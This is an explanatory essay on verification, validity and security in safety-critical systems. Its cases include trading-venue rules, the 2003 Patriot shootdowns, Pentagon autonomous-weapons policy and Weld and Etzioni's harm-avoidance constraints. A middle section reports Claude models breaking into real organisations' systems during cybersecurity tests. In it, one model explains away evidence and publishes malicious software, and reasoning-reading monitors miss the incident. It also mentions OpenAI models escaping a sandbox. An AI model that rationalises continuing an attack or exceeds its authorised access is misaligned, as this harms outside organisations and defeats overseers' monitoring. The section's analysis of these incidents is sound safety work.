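A trading venue's rules are better suited to formal proof than a market's behaviour, because the rules are already precise and concern only the venue's own data. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), by Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, describes analyses of such rules. One concerned a venue run by the bank UBS. The SEC had fined UBS in 2015, partly for accepting orders priced in fractions of a cent that jumped ahead of other customers' orders.

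Passmore and Ignatovich translated UBS's published description of the venue into logic and asked whether its ranking of orders was transitive. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A comes before B and B comes before C, A also comes before C. Their software found a counterexample.

It is easy to write such a rule by accident. Suppose that a venue ranks orders at the same price by arrival time, except that it ranks two conditional orders (offers that the customer must confirm before trading) by size. Three orders arrive at the same price:

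- A is a conditional order for 100 shares and arrives first.
- B is an ordinary order and arrives second.
- C is a conditional order for 500 shares and arrives third.

Order A ranks ahead of order B, and B ahead of order C, because A arrived first and C last. But C ranks ahead of A, because both are conditional and C is larger. No order is first in the queue, so which one trades first may depend on which pair the computer happens to compare first.

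Each part of the rule sounds fair, and tests with two orders would never reveal the problem. The analysis shows that a computer can find an unfair or meaningless rule before a venue opens, provided that someone thinks to check for transitivity. It covered UBS's description and not its running code, so it doesn't show that any customer lost a trade because of the problem.

### Why assumptions are weakest in war

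A weapon's designers must make assumptions about how enemies, civilians and friendly forces look and behave, and the enemy has a strong incentive to make those assumptions false. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, describes a test of a DARPA system for detecting approaching people. Engineers trained it for several days on Marines walking around. The Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

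The Marines had no special knowledge of the network and no computing power, and a real enemy would have weeks to find better tricks. Realistic tests are also scarce. The real enemy doesn't take part, so testers have to guess what it will do, and they can't fire at a crowd of fighters and civilians to see whom the weapon hits.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who commanded a platoon of Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks that weapons that choose their own targets may work high in the air or on the open sea, where there is little they could misidentify. On a city street, however, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

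### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Targets can be hard to identify even when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can identify and fire at incoming missiles automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered many types used around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide whether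 to fire, and they couldn't easily consult others with a wider view of the sky because the battery lacked its full communications equipment.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It judged that the system had done well against ballistic missiles, but that its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war in Iraq. Crews had learned to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

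It also reported that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Suppose, for simplicity, that every sortie passed a Patriot battery once and that the software mistook one friendly plane in 10,000 for a missile. There would be about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. In a war with thousands of missiles and few friendly planes, nearly all of the same software's alarms would be real. The share of false alarms therefore depends on the numbers of missiles and friendly planes in the sky, as well as on the software's error rate.

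The Tornado case was mainly a failure of validity. The software applied its criteria, but the criteria were wrong for Iraq, and the design relied on transponders that could fail. The crew's approval was not an independent check, because they got most of their information from the same system.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The January 2023 text replaced one from 2012 and was in force when the White House ordered an update in June 2026.

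Under this text, every autonomous weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation of its hardware and software, followed by realistic tests. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and try to break into the weapon through its computer systems. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work. As in most of industry, "verification" here includes testing and does not require proof.

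The level of assurance required rises with the possible consequences of hitting the wrong target or of an intruder taking control, but the directive sets no numerical threshold. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable.

The 2023 revision also changed what testing has to achieve. The earlier text required measures to "ensure" that weapons work properly, while the newer one requires "sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre, in an annotated version published by CNAS (2023), calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against new enemy tactics.

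Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before full development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in urgent cases. The review also doesn't apply to supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons, a category that probably includes Patriot. These systems must still meet the testing requirements.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

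Outsiders can't tell how well the review process works. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it, and DefenseScoop (2026) found that they still disclosed little.

### Pressure to move faster in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It calls for faster adoption of AI but also for reliable and controllable systems, and gives officials 120 days to draft standard methods for testing, verification and validation.

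A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the update. Gallego (2026) worried that it might compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, and whether it had considered that an adversary might deliberately provoke an incident with an autonomous weapon to turn host countries against American bases. An adversary could do this by disguising a civilian target to fit the weapon's criteria, without breaking into the weapon itself.

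In Congress, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

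### The Minab school strike

The deadliest error discussed in the 2026 debate was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February. On current evidence, the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon as the directive defines one. American forces in the war were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that helps people find and choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

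Accounts of what went wrong conflict. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

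If the intelligence was out of date, a false assumption about the building caused the deaths, and even software that processed the data perfectly would have produced the same target. If people approved the target without checking it because they trusted the system, human review failed as it had with the Patriot crews. Both explanations could be true, and nobody outside the investigation can yet say how much each contributed.

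Human approval may offer little protection at this pace, because requiring a person to approve every strike doesn't guarantee that the person has time to discover a mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Each target could have had much more attention than that, since many teams work at once and may have chosen targets days in advance.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who controls the software

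Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over autonomous weapons before the war. In February 2026 Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. He said that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

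The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but insisted on freedom to use the model for every lawful purpose. It argued that elected governments and military commanders should make such decisions, not a supplier. In June it said that a human is always in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is a statement about current practice, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop.

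The June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable a military AI system or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary on the memorandum describes this clause as largely a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

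Anthropic and the White House were concerned with different parts of assurance. Anthropic worried that the model might choose the wrong targets. The White House worried about security, since a weapon would be seriously vulnerable if its supplier could switch it off during a battle or if an enemy broke into the supplier. But suppliers also use remote access to fix faults, as Waymo does when it updates its fleet. If the supplier can't change the model without approval, the military must be able to find and correct the model's faults quickly.

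### Whether any evidence could be enough

The case for autonomous weapons starts from how often people make mistakes. Ramos describes a firefight in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an enemy position. He gave the order to fire, and two of his own Rangers were wounded. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could do better than soldiers, because a robot doesn't act out of fear or revenge and can hold fire until someone shoots at it. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect. The June memorandum claims more generally that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians.

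Developers could also prove that a weapon obeys some useful limits. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or to stop or ask for instructions if it can't. A verified monitor like the one in HACMS could enforce this, provided it had position data that an enemy couldn't jam or falsify.

Arkin's argument shows that autonomous weapons could be better than soldiers, but not that any particular weapon is. Evidence for a particular weapon would be very hard to collect. By the rule of three, ruling out an error rate above one wrong target in a thousand requires 3,000 attacks without a mistake. Those attacks would have to resemble future ones, but the enemy would keep changing its behaviour, partly in response to them. Somebody would also have to identify the dead, and armies often can't do this or don't publish the results.

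Ramos draws the opposite conclusion from his own mistake. He thinks AI could have helped by pointing out contradictions in his information, but should never make the decision in close combat, because it computes and does not judge. Claims about what AI will never be able to do are risky. His argument that ground war is deceptive by design is stronger, because it remains true however capable the software becomes. Better software would resist more tricks, but the enemy may also have better software.

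Evidence is easier to collect for some systems than for others. A ship's defence against incoming missiles encounters few kinds of object, and its crew can test it with target missiles and switch it on only when an attack is likely. Errors are still possible, as the Patriot cases show, but people can describe the conditions for safe use and check many of them. They can't do either for a weapon that searches a city for individual fighters.

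Some opponents would reject such a weapon even if it never made an error. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that letting a machine decide to kill a person may be inherently wrong, because a human should weigh the value of that life. One reply is that mines and artillery shells also kill without weighing anyone's life. But a person usually chooses where a shell goes, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

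Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended, on both practical and moral grounds, banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It recommends limiting what the rest can target, and where and for how long they can operate. Many governments favour a similar approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. A group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, with a mandate to finish in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly can vote by majority but can't bind its members. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of the Assembly's committees,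 and five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

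## Whether the three questions can be kept apart

The argument for keeping verification, validity and security apart is that each question needs different evidence and a different repair, which matters when somebody has to decide what to fix after a failure. Engineers can check a program against its specification without knowing anything about pilots or weather, but they have to study both to find out whether the specification is right. Finding out whether an intruder could take over usually means having skilled people try. Evidence about one question can be useless for another. For example, a proof that the 737 MAX's software met its specification would have been useless for judging its design. Carmakers have a separate standard for each question.

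### A repair test

One can classify a failure by the repair that would have prevented it: correcting the program (including its installation and configuration) so that it meets its specification, changing the specification or the assumptions behind it, or keeping an intruder out.

In this test, a repair counts only if it removes the cause of the failure. Otherwise almost every failure would count as a fault in the specification, because designers could nearly always have required one more safeguard. For example, safety hardware like its predecessor's would have saved lives in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine but left the programming errors in place.

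An asterisk marks the failures that fit two columns.

| Failure | Correct the program | Change the specification or assumptions | Keep an intruder out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therac-25 | yes | | |
| Knight Capital's unwanted trades | yes | | |
| 737 MAX crashes | | yes | |
| Uber's fatal crash in Tempe | | yes | |
| Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes* | yes | yes | |
| Jeep takeover* | yes | | yes |
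| Yacht led off course by false GPS signals* | | yes | yes |
| Email assistant that hid a deadline* | | yes | yes |

The Waymo row fits two columns only because it covers several incidents with different causes, so a separate row for each incident would remove the overlap. The last three rows can't be split this way. Closing the Jeep's open port, for instance, would have both corrected a mistake and kept the researchers out.

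### Every intrusion needs a weakness

No failure in the table belongs to the intruder column alone. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains why. It defines a vulnerability as a fault inside a system that lets something outside do harm, and holds that nothing outside can cause an error without one. A successful intruder has therefore always found a weakness that designers could, at least in principle, have removed. Sometimes the designers knew about it and left it to save money or make the system easier to use.

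The same weakness can therefore be a failure of validity or of security, depending on whether an attacker exploits it. The signature method HAWK rested on a false assumption, but nobody had deployed it, so this was a failure of validity. If a bank had been using the same design and a thief had forged a signature, it would have been a failure of security. Similarly, a car's camera may miss an obstacle because the night is dark or because somebody has painted the obstacle black. Adding radar could help in both cases.

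Avižienis and colleagues avoid the relabelling by describing the weakness and its trigger separately. They sort faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault arises during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether anyone meant harm. With two options for each viewpoint, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. A missing check in a program is typically an internal fault introduced by accident during development. An attack that exploits it is a separate fault, external and malicious, that occurs during use, so the missing check is classified the same way whether or not anyone attacks.

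### Security as a theorem about every possible attacker

Some security requirements can be written as verification theorems, with an attacker in the environment. Suppose a payroll program and a game share a computer's 10 blocks of memory. The payroll program holds secret information about whether the company is about to cut jobs. It needs 2 blocks if the company is not and 8 if it is.

The game requests 5 blocks. If the answer is no, 8 blocks are free and the request succeeds. If the answer is yes, only 2 are free and the operating system denies the request. The result reveals the secret to the game, even though the game hasn't read any of the payroll program's data. If the operating system instead reserved 5 blocks for each program, the request would succeed in either case and reveal nothing.

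The requirement is that the secret makes no difference to anything the game can observe. For every program *A* that might run in place of the game, and every two values *s* and *t* of the secret,

what *A* observes when the secret is *s* = what *A* observes when the secret is *t*

This statement covers the attacker because it applies to "every program *A*". In the notation of the braking theorem, φ allows the other program to do anything the operating system permits, and ψ is the equation. Proving the statement counts as verification in the strict sense.

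In 2013 Klein and colleagues completed a proof of this general kind for seL4, covering all 8,830 lines of its C code. Their original proof was not enough because its specification let the kernel run any ready task. A kernel could have met this specification while choosing the next task according to a secret, which would have leaked the secret to any program that could see the order in which tasks ran. seL4's list of proofs therefore has separate entries for functional correctness and security enforcement, which covers integrity, availability and confidentiality. Both kinds of proof use the same method, but proving security requires someone to state the security requirement.

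The theorem also has its own assumptions, including that the mathematical model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can pass. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says this is false. The proof covers information that leaks through what the kernel stores, but not through how long operations take. The theorem therefore does not rule out attacks that measure timing, just as the braking theorem did not account for rain.

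### What merging the questions gains and loses

Merging the questions lets one proof cover both accidental faults and attacks. The partitions that protected the HACMS quadcopter when attackers destroyed its camera program would also have protected it if that program had crashed by itself. Russell and colleagues describe low-level protection against exploitation as "closely tied to verifiability and freedom from bugs". Merging also produces a single list of assumptions, each of which could fail by accident or be targeted by an attacker.

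But a merged list must still distinguish accidents from attacks, because each entry needs one figure for how often the assumption fails by chance and another for how much it would cost someone to make it fail. A ship's GPS might give a false position by chance once in 100,000 voyages, while anyone with a few thousand dollars of equipment could make it do so at will.

Merging the questions can also hide the fastest repair. With the Jeeps, blocking the port on the mobile network was much quicker than updating the cars. An engineer who thought of the problem only as a faulty program might have overlooked the network. The effects of publicity also depend on the kind of flaw. A carmaker that discovers bad brakes should warn every owner immediately, but one that discovers a way to take over its cars may need to prepare a repair before publishing the details.

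The questions are not independent, because every intrusion exploits a weakness in the program or its assumptions. They are still worth asking separately, because a proof that a system resists every attacker in a model does not show whether real attackers will stay within that model. People find that out by attacking the system.

### Four break-ins during safety tests

In all the cases so far, the intruder came from outside the system under study, but the system itself can also be the intruder. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on three occasions a Claude model had gained access to the systems of real organisations. In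 September, after further searches, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

In all four tests, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have internet access, because someone had misconfigured the test environment, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests, had noticed. The instructions also didn't limit which systems the model could attack. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards against misuse that its released models have.

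The company examined three of the incidents in depth. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | How its written reasoning treated the evidence | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but took it to be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |
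| Internal research model | Concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, then realised that its target was real | Stopped |

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. In Anthropic's account, the models had acted reasonably on false information.

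In September Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis, saying it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now judged two kinds of behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence so as to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it had done.

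The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted only about 1% that way. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

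### Applying the test to the break-ins

The repair test has a different result for each part of the arrangement. The test environment was supposed to be sealed and wasn't, so it failed to meet its specification, like Knight Capital's eighth server. Anthropic believes closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents.

The instructions contained a false assumption and omitted a requirement, both failures of validity. Correcting them would have helped, but perhaps not enough. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. If the model took three more turns after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%. Opus 4.7 had a different weakness, in that it identified the company as real but hardly ever assessed whether it had permission to attack. It attacked much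 less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The models themselves are harder to classify. Anthropic intended Mythos 5 to notice the evidence and stop, and it failed to do so. That is a verification failure in the broad sense, though nobody had a formal specification to check the model against. But if training had rewarded persistence regardless of the consequences, the reward would have been a bad specification, and this would be a validity failure. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause, so nobody can say which repair would remove it.

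Two other incidents from 2026 show that sealing the environment does not always solve the problem. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so closing the connection would have meant running a different test.

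### Who the unauthorised party is

For the organisations that suffered the break-ins, the unauthorised party in the 2015 definition of security is clear, because they had given permission to neither Anthropic nor its model. Defences able to keep out a human intruder might also have kept out the model.

From Anthropic's side, the definition fits badly because nobody had broken into the model or tampered with it. Anthropic had told it to attack without saying where to stop. The model was authorised to use the test environment, but Anthropic had no right to authorise attacks on other people's computers, so the model was an intruder everywhere else.

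The definition also requires intentional manipulation, and it is unclear whether there was any. Avižienis and colleagues allow intruders to be "other systems" instead of people, but they require an intruder to be malicious, and Anthropic's models were trying to complete an exercise. The models' actions are closer to another of the paper's categories, deliberate but non-malicious faults, which includes breaking a rule without realising the damage this might do. Whether this category fits depends on what the model realised, and Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

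*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written for Google DeepMind, has the same difficulty because it sorts risks partly by who intends harm. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake, it causes harm without knowing. The fourth group, structural risks, arises from the interaction of many people or systems, with none of them individually at fault. Under Anthropic's July diagnosis, the break-ins would be mistakes. Its September diagnosis moves at least the Mythos 5 incident towards misalignment, although the facts of the break-in stayed the same. However, Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias learned in training, and they accept that one case can belong to several groups.

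Developers can also work around the problem by treating the AI as an "untrusted insider", restricting its access and monitoring what it does without settling whether it is mistaken, reckless or hostile. A bank similarly limits what each employee can do alone without first deciding which employees are dishonest. The monitoring has to rely on more than the model's own account. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

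This approach applies security methods to a problem that the 2015 definition of security leaves out. The definition could cover it by dropping the word "intentional" and counting a system as an unauthorised party whenever it goes beyond what the owner of the affected computer has permitted. The break-ins would then be security failures regardless of what the model knew.

### Other ways to divide the subject

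Other classifications divide the subject differently. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories. Specification concerns whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions, robustness whether it stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions or under attack, and assurance whether people can understand and monitor it.

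*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, is closer to traditional engineering. It divides development into specification and validation, design, and verification, and has separate parts for assessing risks and for controlling systems after release.

| Classification | What it separates that the 2015 agenda joins | What it joins that the 2015 agenda separates |
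| --- | --- | --- |
| Avižienis and colleagues | A weakness and the event that triggers it | Programs that break their specification and programs with a bad one, both of which count as service failures |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Making a system safe and being able to inspect it | Unfamiliar conditions and attackers, under robustness |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Designing a system and checking it | Unfamiliar inputs and attacks, mostly under design |

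*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* divides validity in two by separating the world model from the safety specification. A false belief about the road would be a fault in the world model, while a badly chosen goal would be a fault in the specification. The 2015 agenda covers both problems under one heading.

The vocabulary can confuse anyone who reads several of these works together. DeepMind uses "assurance" for understanding and monitoring a system, while the Singapore document uses it for the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended. The Singapore document also uses "validation" for the question "did I build the right system?" and "validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Its glossary does not present these definitions as better than others.

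Russell and Tegmark, who wrote the 2015 agenda with a third author, helped to plan the Singapore document, which has no separate heading for security. Grouping attacks with unfamiliar inputs makes sense for learned components, because training on difficult examples can help with both. But a developer may then test for both with random samples, a mistake that the 2015 division makes less likely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the same arrangement for development and places its section on attacks under design. It covers general-purpose AI and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It adds a fourth main area, societal resilience, because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

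Anthropic's break-ins fit best under control, the fourth area in the 2015 agenda and a main heading in both Singapore documents. In each run in the four incidents, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, and no one intervened. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

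## Whether society rejects autonomous agents that cannot be shown safe

In the tests that led to the break-ins, the instructions gave Anthropic's models a goal but did not specify which computers to leave alone. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, had tried to solve this problem for much simpler programs. In one of their examples, a robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software robot told to get a disk below 90% full deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

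Weld and Etzioni predicted that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is "some credible means of making them safe", a
 prediction that Russell and colleagues quoted in 2015. The title of their paper refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. This law takes priority over obeying orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version that a program could follow, so they had to define harm precisely and find a quick way to check for it.

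### Two kinds of constraint

An agent could score every possible outcome and avoid the bad ones, but finding the best plan could, in the worst case, require examining every plan. Proving in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would also take too long. Weld and Etzioni instead had the user list conditions for the agent to protect.

A `dont-disturb` constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and let W₁ to Wₙ be the states after each of its *n* actions. The plan satisfies `dont-disturb`(C) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

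if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

If C is about files in general, the rule applies to each file separately. For example, if C is "file *f* is private", the agent must not expose any file that was private at the start, but it doesn't have to hide one that was already public.

Ordinary requirements can contradict each other, as the pool cover's rules did on a cold morning, but constraints like `dont-disturb` can't, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. They can still be vacuous. Weld and Etzioni write that `dont-disturb`(P and not P) would forbid the agent to change P at all, but by their own definition it forbids nothing, since "P and not P" is never true in W₀. Preventing any change to P takes two constraints, `dont-disturb`(P) and `dont-disturb`(not P).

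A `restore` constraint is weaker. The agent may make the condition false while it works, but must make it true again by the end unless the user's goal requires it to be false. An agent that searches old mail may therefore uncompress the files if it compresses them again afterwards.

`dont-disturb` takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over `restore`. The agent must therefore refuse to free disk space if the only way is to destroy a protected document, but it carries out an order even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

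### Four ways to deal with a threatened file

Suppose that the disk is 95% full and the user wants it below 90%. The user has also set this constraint, at a time when people commonly kept backups on magnetic tape:

`dont-disturb`(*f* is on tape, or *f* is on the disk)

The planner, which assembles the agent's list of actions, considers deleting *paper.tex*, a document with no backup. Deleting it would make "*paper.tex* is on the disk" false. The whole condition would then hold only if *paper.tex* is on tape, so the planner infers that the deletion does harm if it is not. The planner has four possible responses.

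| Response | When the planner can use it | For *paper.tex* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disavow | The effect was already true before the agent started | Impossible, because the file was on the disk |
| Confront | The action has the harmful effect only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | Impossible, because deleting a file always removes it |
| Evade | The planner can make sure that the effect doesn't break the constraint | Copy the file to tape first |
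| Refuse | At any time | Drop the deletion and look for another way to free space |

The planner must therefore archive the file or refuse to delete it. If the computer has no tape drive, the planner can only refuse, and the disk stays full if there is nothing else to delete. Confronting would work for a different command, such as copying a file into a folder, which destroys an existing file only if the two have the same name, because the planner could rename one of them first.

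These checks take little computing time. Testing an action against a constraint takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of effects the action has and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint. Testing an action with ten effects against 50 constraints of two statements each takes 10 × 2 × 50 = 1,000 comparisons. Refusing takes a fixed amount of time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the description of W₀, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition to prevent. Evading takes the time needed to work backwards from "the file is safe after the deletion" to what must be true before it.

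Finding a whole plan can take much longer than checking one action. Each refusal removes an option. This sometimes shortens the search, but it can also make the planner search much further for a safe plan, or search forever.

For `restore` constraints, the planner first finds a way to achieve the goal, then adds steps to clean up. Those steps need checking too, since wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. When the planner can't find a way to clean up one mess, it skips it and moves on to the next. It may leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided, because it chose the main plan without regard to tidiness. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they studied, where most actions were easy to reverse.

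### Which of the three questions this answers

The method addresses verification by having the planner build only plans that satisfy the `dont-disturb` constraints, so nobody has to check the plans afterwards. In the notation of the braking theorem, those constraints are ψ. The assumptions φ are that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action is a single step with a predictable result.

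These assumptions fail on any shared computer. If the agent copies *paper.tex* to tape at 9:00, the user adds a page at 9:05, and the agent deletes the file at 9:10, the new page is lost even though the planner made no mistake. Weld and Etzioni thought the most important assumptions to relax were that the world is static and fully known. *Beyond Asimov* later made a similar point about physical robots, which have limited resources and work in uncertain, changing situations.

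The constraints also help with validity by letting users describe harm, but the planner can't detect what a user forgot to list. Someone who protects only documents may lose photographs. Weld and Etzioni had no good way to limit how much of a resource an agent uses up, or to make it protect people from their own mistakes. They expected users to find an agent that tried to prevent such mistakes extremely annoying.

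The method doesn't address security. An attacker who could edit the constraints, or convince the agent that a backup existed, could get the file deleted.

Another difficulty with using the method on a modern AI agent is that the planner needs a list of every effect of every action. Nobody has such a list for an agent that can run any command on a computer connected to the internet.

### A prediction and a call to act

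Weld and Etzioni presented as Asimov's concern the prediction that society will reject autonomous agents that cannot be shown safe, and they offered no evidence for it. Their "call to arms" was a separate argument that researchers need a credible and practical way to make autonomous agents obey the First Law before anyone releases them into the real world.

Researchers' work on safety is needed whether or not society rejects autonomous agents that cannot be shown safe. If people always rejected unsafe agents, developers would have a commercial reason to make them safe, and the public would have some protection even if researchers did nothing. The work matters more if people accept unsafe agents.

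A method for making agents safe is credible if people believe in it, and sound if it works. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX was credible enough for the plane to enter service, but it wasn't sound. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, yet most Americans would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. The prediction that society will reject agents that cannot be shown safe is about credibility, but a method has to be sound to protect people.

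The prediction also covers only agents that lack a credible means of making them safe, so it doesn't imply that people will accept every agent that has one. Public unease about Waymo's cars is therefore compatible with it, and so is Waymo's growth if people find its safety record credible. Only an agent that society accepted without any credible means of making it safe would be a counterexample.

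### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), came closest to being rejected in the way Weld and Etzioni predicted. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023).

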